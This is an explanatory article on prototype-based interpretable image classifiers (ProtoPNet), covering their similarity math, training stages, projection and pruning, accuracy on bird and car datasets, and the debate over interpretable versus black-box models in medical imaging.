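# Prototype-based interpretable networks (ProtoPNet) and their use in medical image classification

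## What these networks are and the background needed

A prototypical-part network is a program that classifies an image by comparing parts of it with prototypes, which stand for typical parts of the training images. Each close match adds to the score of one or more classes, and the class with the highest total is the network's prediction. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first such network, ProtoPNet, with photographs of birds and cars, and was presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2019. ProtoPNet's explanations show which parts of the new image look like which parts of training images. Other groups have since built versions for medical images, including mammograms and ultrasound scans.

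Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, built one of these versions to estimate gestational age (the time since a pregnancy began) from a single ultrasound image of the fetal head. The clinician sees the scan and an estimated age range of about two weeks, next to a few scans from the training set. Heat maps and boxes mark the regions that the network matched. The clinician can infer from each match that the fetus is probably in the same age range as the one in the training scan, because the matched regions look alike. Four matches account for, on average, 80% of what goes into the network's estimate.

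### From pixels to a class score

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. A convolutional neural network passes this grid through a series of layers, each with many filters. A filter is a small block of weights, often three cells by three. The layer slides it across the grid, multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath at each position, and adds up the products. The sum is large wherever the image contains the pattern that the weights fit, such as a bright horizontal edge. The next layer does the same to the output of the first, so its filters respond to combinations of edges, and filters in later layers respond to larger arrangements.

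In ProtoPNet, the part of the network called the backbone reduces a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. This list is called a feature vector, and the network uses it as a description of one region of the image. A cell with its vector is called a latent patch.

An ordinary classifier combines the contents of the grid into one total per class, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If v_k is the logit of class k, its probability is

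p_k = exp(v_k) / (exp(v_1) + exp(v_2) + … + exp(v_K)),

where K is the number of classes. Take a network that sorts breast masses by their margin into spiculated (spiky), indistinct and circumscribed (sharply bounded). Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%.

Training sets the weights, which start out random or come from a network already trained on everyday photographs. The developers supply images with known labels, and the training program computes a penalty for each image, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. In the example, the penalty is 0.41 if the mass really is spiculated and 2.41 if it is circumscribed. The program uses calculus to find whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the average penalty, makes those changes, and repeats the process many thousands of times. The feature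 vectors are hard to read in large part because no one chooses the patterns that the filters end up fitting.

A prototypical-part network adds a layer between the grid and the logits. This layer stores prototypes, which are vectors of the same length as a latent patch. It computes a similarity score for each prototype, which increases as the distance between the prototype and the closest latent patch shrinks. The logits are weighted sums of these scores. During training, a step called projection replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from the training images of its class. Each prototype then equals the encoding of part of a real image, and developers can show that part to a user.

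### How to measure a network's performance

Developers test a network on images that they kept out of training. When the answer is a quantity, such as an age in days, the usual measure is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the error, ignoring its direction:

MAE = (|e_1| + |e_2| + … + |e_n|) / n,

where e_i is the error on case i. Three estimates that are 10 days too high, 4 days too low and 1 day too high have an MAE of 5 days. A plain average of the same errors would be 2.3 days, because the errors partly cancel. The gestational-age network of Nicolson and colleagues had an MAE of 9.4 days.

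For a yes-or-no question such as whether a mass is malignant, the network outputs a score, and someone must choose the cut-off above which a mass counts as positive. A lower cut-off catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of cancers caught against the share of benign masses wrongly flagged, for every possible cut-off. The area under this curve (AUC or AUROC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen malignant mass gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With more than two classes, researchers often compute the area for each class against all the others and average the results.

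Medical test sets are often small, which makes performance estimates uncertain. *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) describes a prototypical-part network for mammograms that predicted malignancy with an AUROC of 0.84. With only 75 test cases, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.74 to 0.94.

### Explanations after the fact and explanations built in

None of these measures explains a particular prediction. A clinician who receives "67% spiculated" from an ordinary network cannot trace that figure back through the network's weights to anything visible in the scan. Such models are called black boxes.

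One remedy is to leave the network as it is and compute an explanation after training, known as a post hoc explanation. In medical imaging the most common is the saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that most affect the output. The usual method computes how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, and colours the pixels accordingly. The map shows little beyond location. Barnett and colleagues note that highlighting a vase is a decent explanation of why a picture contains a vase, but doesn't help explain why a program classed the vase's pattern as Roman and not Asian. Similarly, a map that highlights the edge of a mass doesn't show what kind of edge it is, which is usually what a radiologist needs to know.

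The other remedy is to build a network whose explanation is part of the calculation. In a prototypical-part network, the similarity scores shown to the clinician are the numbers the network added up to reach its logits. This makes the scores faithful by design, where faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. The heat maps and boxes are less certain to be faithful, because drawing them requires a further step, mapping the coarse grid back to the pixels. *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers on these networks by Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), lists misalignment between the grid and the pixels as an open problem.

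The best-known case for building explanations into a model comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who co-authored ProtoPNet. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that a post-hoc explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be equivalent to it, so no one would need the black box. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs (a tenth of them, if it agrees with the model 90% of the time), and the user does not know which.

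Even an approximation that matches a model's predictions can misdescribe how the model works, because two models can reach the same answers from different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

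This dilemma applies most directly to explanations that imitate the black box with a second, simpler model. A saliency map is computed from the network itself, and can be an exact derivative of its output. Rudin objects instead that saliency maps leave out too much. In her example, a photograph of a husky has essentially the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Readers can't see this problem when researchers publish only the map for the correct class.

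Rudin calls the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy a myth. This matters in medicine, where people may object to giving up accuracy for interpretability. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the real gains came from understanding the results and correcting the data. Her theoretical argument is that a finite dataset usually permits many different models of nearly equal accuracy, which she calls a Rashomon set. She conjectures that if this set is large, it probably contains at least one model that people can understand. Most of her evidence concerns tables of meaningful variables, such as age or number of arrests. For images, her main example is ProtoPNet, which she describes as approximately as accurate as the networks it was derived from. Her case for medical scans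 therefore depends heavily on whether later networks of this kind match the accuracy of black boxes.

She then proposes that no one should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version of this rule would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The main reply from medicine came from Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. They accept much of the criticism, agreeing that current explanation techniques fail in ways that can mislead decisions about individual patients, but they reject the proposed solution. They conclude that hospitals should rely on rigorous validation, both on data from the institution that built the model and on data from elsewhere, and that regulators should not require explainability for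 clinical use. They compare such models to drugs or devices that work reliably in trials, whether or not anyone can fully explain the mechanism.

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* similarly warns that a legal duty to explain black boxes would currently mean providing post-hoc explanations. It also suggests that developers favour black boxes because people believe they perform better on data such as images. Hatherley (2025), in *Data over dialogue*, adds that some post-hoc explanations may be useless and others may influence clinicians in ways that make the system less useful.

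Most of this criticism is aimed at post-hoc methods, so it does not rule out networks with built-in explanations. The main disagreement is about which errors validation can catch. Rudin cites a chest X-ray network that had learned to use the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of equipment rather than disease. Tests at a hospital with other equipment might expose such a shortcut, but tests on similar data would not. Barnett and colleagues had this problem when they first applied ProtoPNet to mammograms. Validation accuracy was high, yet the network relied on medically irrelevant regions. The built-in explanation did not prevent the error, but it let the developers see it. That does not show that it also helps a clinician with a patient's scan, and in the gestational-age study the explanations brought no significant average gain.

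### Where the idea came from

In artificial intelligence, deciding a new case by its similarity to old ones is called case-based reasoning. The idea is much older than ProtoPNet, and researchers applied it to radiology early. MacRad, a 1995 system, retrieved similar cases from a library of radiology images. In 2000, Floyd, Lo and Tourassi published an algorithm that used past mammographic findings to inform biopsy decisions. Such systems need a good measure of similarity, which is hard to write by hand for raw images.

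Computer vision had its own precursor in "bags of visual words" models, which describe an image by the typical small patches it contains. Like ProtoPNet, they compare new images with a learned set of parts, but they extract features with a fixed, hand-designed procedure and learn the patches separately from the classifier. ProtoPNet trains the features and the prototypes together, so its measure of similarity adapts to the task.

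*The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) describes a method, first presented in 2014, that sorts data into clusters and represents each cluster by one real observation, its prototype. The model also picks out the features that matter for each cluster. In a toy dataset of cartoon faces, one cluster's prototype is a green, square face, and the model marks colour and shape as important and the eyes and mouth as irrelevant. In an experiment, people who saw prototypes and their important features did significantly better on a task that required understanding the clusters than people who saw the lists of probabilities that a standard clustering model produces.

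Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) built prototypes into a neural network in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*. Their network has an encoder, which compresses a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit into 40 numbers, and a decoder, which turns those numbers back into an image. It classifies a digit by the distances between its 40 numbers and 15 learned prototypes. Each prototype represents a whole image, which the decoder can display. The network was only slightly less accurate than a comparable ordinary network, scoring 99.22% against 99.23% on the test digits. On computer-generated pictures of cars, where the task was to name the viewing angle, it scored 93.5% against 94.2%.

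These were small, simple images. According to Chen and colleagues, the decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes when the network is trained on natural photographs. Li, Chen and Rudin co-wrote both papers, so they knew the earlier network well. ProtoPNet has no decoder. Projection ties each prototype to a real training patch, so the developers can display the patch itself. ProtoPNet also compares parts of images, where the earlier network compared whole images, so a bird's head and wing can each match a different prototype.

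ProtoPNets are sometimes confused with the similarly named networks in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017), which address a different problem, recognising new classes from perhaps one or five examples of each. These networks encode each example as a whole image and use the mean of a class's vectors as its single prototype. A new image is assigned to the class with the nearest mean. With more than one example, the mean generally corresponds to no real image, and the method is not designed to explain its answers. Papers on medical imaging use "prototypical network" for both families, so a reader has to check which one is meant.

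In their survey, Elhadri and colleagues give three reasons why ProtoPNet counts as inherently interpretable. Its final layer is a simple weighted sum, its decision rests only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the design, but the third is an empirical claim that may not hold for a given network. They find that the quality and number of the prototypes are the main unsolved problem, and that these networks are not yet a competitive alternative to post-hoc explanation.

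## How an image is turned into a prediction

ProtoPNet's backbone turns a photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of latent patches, each of which is a list of numbers. The backbone's last layer maps every number into the range from 0 to 1. The rest of the calculation uses only these 49 lists.

Each prototype is a list of numbers of the same length as a latent patch. For 200 bird species, Chen and colleagues used ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in all. The network compares every prototype with every latent patch, which makes 98,000 comparisons for one photograph. It keeps only the highest similarity score for each prototype. For each species, it then computes a logit as a weighted sum of these 2,000 scores, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The prototypes and weights were already fixed during training.

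### From distance to similarity

To compare a latent patch z with a prototype p, the network subtracts one list from the other, squares the differences and adds them up:

d² = (z_1 − p_1)² + (z_2 − p_2)² + … + (z_D − p_D)²,

where D is the length of the lists. Identical lists give 0. The similarity score is

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)),

where log is the natural logarithm and ε is a very small positive number, here 0.0001. The fraction can be rewritten as 1 + (1 − ε) / (d² + ε). The distance now appears only in the denominator, so the score must rise as the distance falls.

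The small number ε prevents division by zero when the match is perfect (Nauta, Jutte and colleagues, 2020, *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*). It also caps the score, at 9.21 if ε is 0.0001. At large distances, the fraction approaches 1 and the score approaches 0 without becoming negative, so a patch that looks nothing like the prototype adds almost nothing. The score rises fastest for close matches, so a few very close matches can outweigh many vague ones. Cutting d² from 10 to 1 adds about 0.6 to the score, while cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 2.2.

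Some later accounts of ProtoPNet leave the square out of the formula. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, print d where the original has d². Nauta and colleagues describe a squared distance in words but write it as d, which a reader could mistake for the unsquared distance. Using d instead of d² changes the results, as the example below shows.

*Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)* (Moffett, Willard and colleagues, 2026) replaced the distance with a measure based on the angle between the two vectors. This made the original ProtoPNet much less sensitive to the settings developers choose before training.

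### A worked example

Take a network with two classes, A and B, and two prototypes for each. For a new image, the closest latent patch to each prototype gives these scores:

| Prototype | Smallest d² | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| A2 | 0.1 | 2.40 |
| B1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| B2 | 4 | 0.22 |

Suppose each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other. The logit of class A is 4.61 + 2.40, which is about 7.00 when the unrounded values are added, and the logit of class B is 0.92. Softmax gives class A a probability of exp(7.00) / (exp(7.00) + exp(0.92)), or about 99.8%.

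If the formula used the unsquared distance, the same image would give logits of 3.82 and 1.10, and class A would get a probability of only 94%. Squaring makes distances below 1 smaller and distances above 1 larger, which widens the gap between good and poor matches.

The example uses simplified weights. Chen and colleagues start with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between the prototype and every other class, so similarity to a class B prototype lowers the score for class A. With these weights, the logits in the example would be 6.54 and −2.58, and class A would get 99.99%. The last stage of training adjusts the weights and pushes the negative ones towards 0 so that the network relies less on reasoning of the form "this is species A because it does not look like species B".

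This method does not force the final weights to be positive, and some can stay slightly below 0. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) gives only the starting values of 1 and −0.5 in its summary of ProtoPNet, so a reader could think that a trained network still uses them.

### Reading the scores as a scoring sheet

Because the last step is a weighted sum, developers can print it as a scoring sheet with one row per prototype. Chen and colleagues do this for a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, showing the three highest-scoring prototypes of the correct species and of an incorrect one, the red-cockaded woodpecker. In the table below, "All others" is the species' total minus the three rows above it.

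| Species | Prototype | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied | Head | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| | Wing | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| | Third match | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| | All others | | | 15.807 |
| | **Total** | | | **32.736** |
| Red-cockaded | First match | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| | Second match | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| | Third match | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
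| | All others | | | 9.924 |
| | **Total** | | | **16.886** |

The weights are all close to 1, so nearly all of the difference comes from the similarity scores. Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained three ProtoPNets on the same collection of bird images, regard a score of 4 or more as very high in practice. The correct species' head and wing prototypes both reach that score, and none of the rival's prototypes does. If ε is 0.0001, the head score corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.0014, compared with 0.094 for the rival's best match.

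The three rows for the correct species make up only 52% of its points, so a reader who sees just those rows sees about half of the evidence. In the gestational-age network of Nicolson and colleagues, four matches cover 80% of the evidence on average.

The totals also contain information that is lost in the probabilities. The red-cockaded woodpecker's total is more than half the winner's, which makes sense because both birds are woodpeckers. But softmax depends only on the difference between the totals, and a difference of 15.85 gives odds of more than seven million to one. A user who saw only the probability would not learn that the bird looked at all like a red-cockaded woodpecker.

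A sheet can also help explain a mistake. In the 2018 draft of their paper, Chen and colleagues show a Wilson's warbler that the network classed as a prothonotary warbler, by 18.698 points to 15.979. That gap gives odds of about 15 to 1 for the wrong species. The sheet's rows show that the bird's head matched a prothonotary prototype more closely than it matched two of the Wilson's warbler prototypes.

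The sheet is complete only because the final layer has no bias, a constant that many networks add to each class's total regardless of the image. *This Looks Like That There* (Barnes et al., 2022) calls this choice essential for interpreting prototypes as evidence. In a medical network, a bias could raise a common disease's score without any evidence from the scan.

The final layer adds up the prototypes' contributions, so a given similarity score for one prototype always contributes the same number of points, regardless of the other prototypes' scores. The layer therefore cannot apply a rule such as "count this dark area as a cyst only if its edge is smooth" unless a single latent patch already captures both features.

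### What the best match leaves out

Each prototype produces an activation map of 49 similarity scores, and the network keeps only the largest, a step called global max pooling. This suits small abnormalities. If one latent patch of a scan lies at a squared distance of 0.01 from a tumour prototype and the other 48 lie at 4, the largest score is 4.61. The average would be 0.31, barely above the 0.22 of a scan with no close match, so a network that averaged the map could easily miss a small tumour.

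Max pooling also makes each score easy to trace, because the score comes from a single place in the grid. *OPAL* (2026) describes a prototype-based network that still uses max pooling, and presents the selected patch as the exact evidence behind each score.

However, the score does not reflect how often a part occurs. If ten latent patches lay at 0.01, the largest score would still be 4.61, although the average would rise to 1.12. This hardly matters for birds, because each has only one head. On a chest scan, however, a single nodule and a dozen nodules can point to different diseases, and a nodule prototype could give both scans the same score. The loss is smaller when the repeated features are close together, because a tight cluster may fit within one latent patch, whose vector can then reflect the number of features. In one mammogram in the 2018 draft, the network matched irregular calcifications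 (specks of calcium) to malignant prototypes with a similar distribution of specks.

The network can also count one part of an image several times, because several prototypes may match best at the same place. When Chen and colleagues tested a photograph of a Baltimore oriole, the two highest-scoring prototypes both showed the species' golden chest. In another case, two prototypes of the common tern turned out to be the same training patch, so one resemblance was counted twice. A clinician might mistake three matching rows for three separate findings when they all rest on one. *OPAL* reduces this problem by making the prototypes compete at each location, so that one place cannot strongly support several of them.

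Max pooling also discards location, so a prototype of a red head adds the same amount to the score whether it matches in the upper left or the lower right of the photograph. Barnes and colleagues, who study the climate, tested how much this can matter. They generated 9,000 artificial weather maps with areas of high or low pressure in the four quarters, and defined three classes by which quarters had highs and which had lows. ProtoPNet classified 32% of the test maps correctly, about the same as guessing (33%), while an ordinary convolutional network classified 98% correctly.

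One version of ProtoPNet gives each prototype a learned grid of multipliers, which raises or lowers its similarity scores according to location before the network picks the largest. This raised accuracy to 96% in one test. Another test used real weather records to identify the phase of the Madden–Julian oscillation, a band of storms that moves east through the tropics. ProtoPNet's accuracy never exceeded 30%, while the version with multipliers reached 73%.

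The artificial maps were a deliberately extreme case because only location separated the classes. Many medical questions depend only partly on location, but it can be decisive. For example, gas inside the stomach is normal on an X-ray, whereas free gas under the diaphragm can mean a perforated bowel. Fixed multipliers would be harder to use on scans than on weather maps, where a given cell always covers the same part of the Earth. Patients differ in size and position, so developers would first have to align the images.

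The heat map shows the clinician where the match was, even though the score ignores its location. A clinician can therefore discount a match in an implausible place, but the network has already counted it in full. Cropping can also remove location information before the image reaches the network. For their mammogram test, Chen and colleagues cut out a square around each suspicious area, so the network had little information about where in the breast it lay.

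Without the locations of its matches, the network also cannot compare their positions. If a bird's head and wing changed places but their latent patches stayed the same, the total score would not change. On a scan of the fetal head, a ProtoPNet could match both sides of the skull but could not use those matches to measure the distance between them, which doctors use to estimate gestational age. It would have the same difficulty judging whether the two halves of the brain are symmetrical.

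The backbone can make up for some of this because its filters overlap, and in a deep network a latent patch can contain information from well beyond its own cell, including nearby structures and their layout. The weather experiment suggests that developers should not rely on this. *Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, 2022) instead builds arrangement into the prototypes. Each prototype consists of several smaller parts whose relative positions can shift to fit the new image, so a bird can match in different poses. The score depends on finding a group of parts together. This improved accuracy over earlier networks with rigid prototypes.

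## How the network learns its prototypes

A ProtoPNet's scores depend on its backbone weights, its prototypes and its last-layer weights, which Chen and colleagues set in three stages. First they train the backbone and the prototypes together while holding the last layer fixed. Then they replace each prototype with a real latent patch, a step called projection. Finally they adjust the last layer.

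The only labels on the training photographs are species names. No one marks heads or wings, so the choice of parts depends entirely on what reduces the training penalty. The bird collection, CUB-200-2011, has about 30 training photographs per species. Chen and colleagues increased this to about 1,200 per species by rotating, skewing, distorting and mirroring the photographs.

### Training the backbone and the prototypes

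The backbone starts with weights from a network trained on everyday photographs, while the prototypes start as random vectors. Training everything from the start could damage the backbone's weights before the prototypes become useful, so developers often begin with a warm-up. In *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) held the backbone fixed for the first five epochs (passes through the training images) and trained only the prototypes and the few layers just before them. They then trained the backbone and the prototypes together.

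The penalty in this stage has three terms:

penalty = CrossEntropy + λ_1 × Clst + λ_2 × Sep.

CrossEntropy is the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. The other two terms depend on distances:

Clst = average over images of the smallest d² to a prototype of the image's own class,

Sep = −(average over images of the smallest d² to a prototype of any other class).

In both the cluster term (Clst) and the separation term (Sep), d² is the squared distance between a prototype and one of the image's 49 latent patches, and each term uses the smallest value over all patches and eligible prototypes. Reducing Clst pulls at least one patch of each image closer to a prototype of its class. Sep has a minus sign, so reducing it pushes an image's patches away from the nearest prototype of a different class. A prototype that shows plain brown feathers would match many species, so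 the separation term penalises it and favours parts that distinguish a species.

Developers have to choose the numbers λ_1 and λ_2, which set the strength of the pull and the push. Moffett and colleagues ran two searches for good ProtoPNet settings, one centred on strengths of 0.8 and 0.08 and the other on 1 and 0.1. Both central settings made the pull ten times as strong as the push.

In the earlier example, an image of class A had smallest squared distances of 0.01 and 0.1 to the two A prototypes, and 1 and 4 to the two B prototypes. Its cluster term is 0.01 and its separation term is −1. With strengths of 0.8 and 0.08, the two terms add 0.008 and −0.08 to the penalty. The cross-entropy is only about 0.0001, because the network already gives class A a probability of 99.99%. Further training on this image would barely improve the prediction, but it would still push prototype B1 away.

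Throughout this stage, the last layer keeps its starting weights of 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for the others. If these weights could change, the network might reduce its penalty by giving a sparrow prototype a positive weight for gulls. With the weights fixed, a gull image that closely matches a sparrow prototype gets a lower score for "gull", and the network can avoid this only by changing the latent patches or the prototypes.

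The cluster term depends only on the closest prototype of the correct class, so in the example it does not pull prototype A2 toward this image. No term requires the prototypes of one class to differ from each other, which helps explain why a network can end up with two prototypes for the same part.

The pull and the push do not always separate the classes either. At the first projection, Moffett and colleagues compared the images' similarity to prototypes of their own class with their similarity to prototypes of other classes. A ratio above 1 would mean the classes had separated. With ProtoPNet's original distance, the ratio was often between 0.5 and 0.7. The test is hard to pass because an image has far more prototypes from other classes to match by chance. Still, better separation at this point was associated with higher accuracy at the end of training.

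Other networks add terms to the penalty. *This Looks Better than That* (2024) lists several, including one in the mammogram network IAIA-BL that uses radiologists' annotations to guide where prototypes match.

### Projection

At the end of the first stage, a prototype is a list of numbers that training has adjusted. It probably lies near the encodings of some real image parts, but it need not equal any of them, so there may be no picture that shows it exactly. A developer could display the nearest training patch, but the network would be scoring resemblance to something slightly different from that patch.

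Projection removes this difference. For each prototype, the program finds the nearest latent patch among all training images of the prototype's class and copies that patch's numbers into the prototype. With about 30 original photographs per species and 49 latent patches in each, it chooses from about 1,470 patches. For a rare disease with five training scans and a grid of the same size, it would have only 245 to choose from, so the nearest one might be further away.

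The search stays within the class because a prototype counts as evidence for that class. Without this restriction, the evidence for a clay-coloured sparrow could be a picture of another species.

If training continues after projection, the backbone encodes the same patch differently and the stored prototype no longer equals it, so the stages repeat. According to *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020), ProtoPNet projects its prototypes every tenth epoch, whereas the tree-shaped network in that paper needs only one projection, after training. Moffett and colleagues describe a schedule that repeats joint training, projection and last-layer fitting until the results stop improving. The backbone has to stay fixed after the last projection.

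Several prototypes can also end up on the same patch, as two did for the common tern. In their most accurate ProtoPNets for the birds, Moffett and colleagues found that 63% to 82% of the prototypes were distinct with the original distance, depending on the backbone, but only 29% to 39% were with their angle-based measure. A network set up with 2,000 prototypes may therefore have far fewer distinct ones, and earlier papers usually reported only the initial number. If the developers merge the duplicates, the smaller set is easier for a person to review.

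Some later designs omit projection. *OPAL* criticises multi-stage training because the prototypes must track a latent space that keeps changing, and because developers must retune the extra penalty terms for each dataset. It fixes the prototypes in advance and trains the backbone to fit them in a single stage, using only cross-entropy loss. Users still see the image regions that activate each prototype most strongly. These regions are examples of what the prototype responds to, whereas a projected prototype is the encoding of the patch shown.

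### How much does projection change the predictions?

Moving the prototypes changes the similarity scores, so projection could turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that limits this damage. It applies to an image that the network classified correctly before projection, under these assumptions:

- Each prototype's closest latent patch in the image is the same before and after projection.
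- Each prototype moves by only a small fraction of its distance from that patch. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the fraction, which is at most about 5% for δ = 0.1 and 22% for δ = 0.5.
- Every prototype of the correct class has a reasonably close match in the image, at a squared distance of no more than 1 − δ.
- Every class has the same number of prototypes, m′, with a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others.

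The theorem then says that the correct class's logit can fall by at most

Δ = m′ log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)),

and that the logit of any other class can rise by at most the same amount. If the top two logits are at least 2Δ apart, the prediction cannot change. Chen and colleagues summarise this as a guarantee for images that the network predicted correctly "with some confidence".

With ten prototypes per class, the formula gives a Δ of about 6.9 when δ is close to 0 or 1, rising to 8.1 when δ is 0.5. The top two logits must therefore differ by at least 14, or 16 when δ is 0.5. A difference of 14 means odds of about a million to one in favour of the top class. The red-bellied woodpecker in the earlier scoring sheet led its rival by 15.85, which would be enough for some values of δ but not for 0.5.

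The assumption that the weights for other classes are 0 does not hold during projection, when they are −0.5, but this matters little if every class has the same number of prototypes. Each difference between two logits becomes 1.5 times as large, and the order of the classes stays the same. The required difference grows in the same proportion, from about 14 to about 21.

The formula is also more pessimistic than its assumptions require. As δ approaches 0, the prototypes can hardly move, yet Δ never drops below 6.9, because the formula combines two worst cases that cannot happen together. A correct-class score falls only if the prototype ends up further from the patch. Under the assumptions, the squared distance can grow by a factor of at most 1 + δ, so the score falls by at most log(1 + δ). The factor 2 − δ comes from allowing the new distance to be zero, which would raise the score.

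With δ = 0.1, the correct logit can therefore fall by at most 0.95, compared with 7.4 in the published formula. By a similar calculation, any other logit can rise by at most about 1.0. A lead of about 2 would then be enough to keep the prediction unchanged, if the prototypes move by less than 5% of their distance from the image's patches. That condition is strict for the best matches, because a prototype that is already very close to a patch can move only a tiny distance.

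The theorem is thus a reason to keep the cluster term small, which leaves each prototype near real patches, but it is little help in predicting how a particular network will behave. Developers can measure the effect of projection by comparing accuracy on held-out images just before and just after it.

### Fitting the last layer

The third stage changes only the last layer. With 2,000 prototypes and 200 species, this layer has 400,000 weights, of which just 2,000 connect a prototype to its own species. The program minimises

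CrossEntropy + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the other 398,000 weights).

The second part pushes a weight towards 0 unless the weight improves the predictions enough to offset the penalty. This discourages reasoning such as "not class B, therefore class A". On a medical scan, such reasoning could produce a high score for one disease mainly because the scan did not resemble another, and a clinician would have nothing in the image to check. The penalty also shortens the explanation. If all the other weights were 0, each species' sheet would have ten rows instead of 2,000.

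The backbone and the prototypes stay fixed in this stage. This makes the problem convex, so if no small change to the weights reduces the penalty, no large change will either. Chen and colleagues report that this stage improves accuracy after projection. It cannot undo the projection, because the prototypes still equal the same training patches.

### Removing background prototypes

Some prototypes represent background, such as sky, leaves or water. Chen and colleagues noticed that the training patches nearest to a useful prototype mostly come from its own species, while those nearest to a background prototype tend to come from a mixture of species. They use this difference to find and remove background prototypes, a step they call pruning. In the version that Wang and colleagues followed, the program finds the six training patches nearest to each prototype and removes the prototype if fewer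 than three belong to its class.

Wang and colleagues measured how pruning affected accuracy on cropped bird photographs, using a VGG-19 backbone. Pruning removed 666 prototypes from an ordinary ProtoPNet, a third of the total if it had the usual ten per species. Accuracy fell from 78.2% to 74.4%, then recovered to 78.0% after they retrained the last layer. The removed prototypes had therefore contributed to the predictions, but the remaining ones could almost fully replace them.

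The separation term may be partly responsible for background prototypes. Wang and colleagues tried one extra term that pulls prototypes of different classes closer together and another that pushes them further apart. Pruning removed 409 prototypes with the first term and 701 with the second. This is probably because the parts that best distinguish similar species, such as the heads of two kinds of albatross, also look similar, so a strong push moves prototypes away from those parts. The first term also raised pre-pruning accuracy to 79.7%. These figures come from one backbone and one dataset.

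Pruning is based only on which class a prototype's nearest patches belong to, so it will keep a prototype of a background that occurs mainly with one class, such as open sea behind an albatross. The same problem would arise if most chest X-rays of a disease came from one machine that printed a label in the corner. Pruning would keep a prototype of the label because nearly all of its nearest patches would come from the right class. Someone still has to check what the remaining prototypes show.

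### Accuracy on birds and cars

In 2019, Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNets with plain networks that used the same backbones. They trained both on the same photographs, cropped to the bird, and averaged the results of three runs.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Plain network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |
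| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | −2.1 |

No ProtoPNet was more than 3.5 points behind its plain counterpart. Two were ahead, but their counterparts were the weakest plain networks. A developer who could choose any backbone would compare the best ProtoPNet, at 80.2%, with the best plain network, at 82.3%.

Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of B-CNN, a strong black-box network of the time. The combined network still produces a scoring sheet, but with three times as many rows. Combining several plain networks usually improves their accuracy too, so the comparison favours ProtoPNet.

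On full photographs, three single ProtoPNets scored between 72.7% and 75.7%, 4 to 6 percentage points lower than with the same backbones on cropped photographs. Combining the three raised the score to 80.8%. On Stanford Cars, which contains photographs of 196 car models, a combination of three ProtoPNets reached 91.4%, compared with 91.3% for B-CNN and 93.8% for the best network without prototypes that Wang and colleagues list.

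These results are now mainly of historical interest. *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) reached 87.6% on the same bird collection with a single prototype-based network built on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer backbone that scored 88.4% on its own. On cars, the prototype version scored 92.6% and the plain one 92.4%. *OPAL*, also from 2026, used the same type of backbone and scored 85.6% on the birds, compared with 84.2% for its plain counterpart. But that counterpart scored 4.2 points lower than the plain network in *ProtoQuant*, which also scored higher than *OPAL*'s prototype version. A claim that prototypes do not reduce accuracy therefore depends on how well the researchers trained the plain network.

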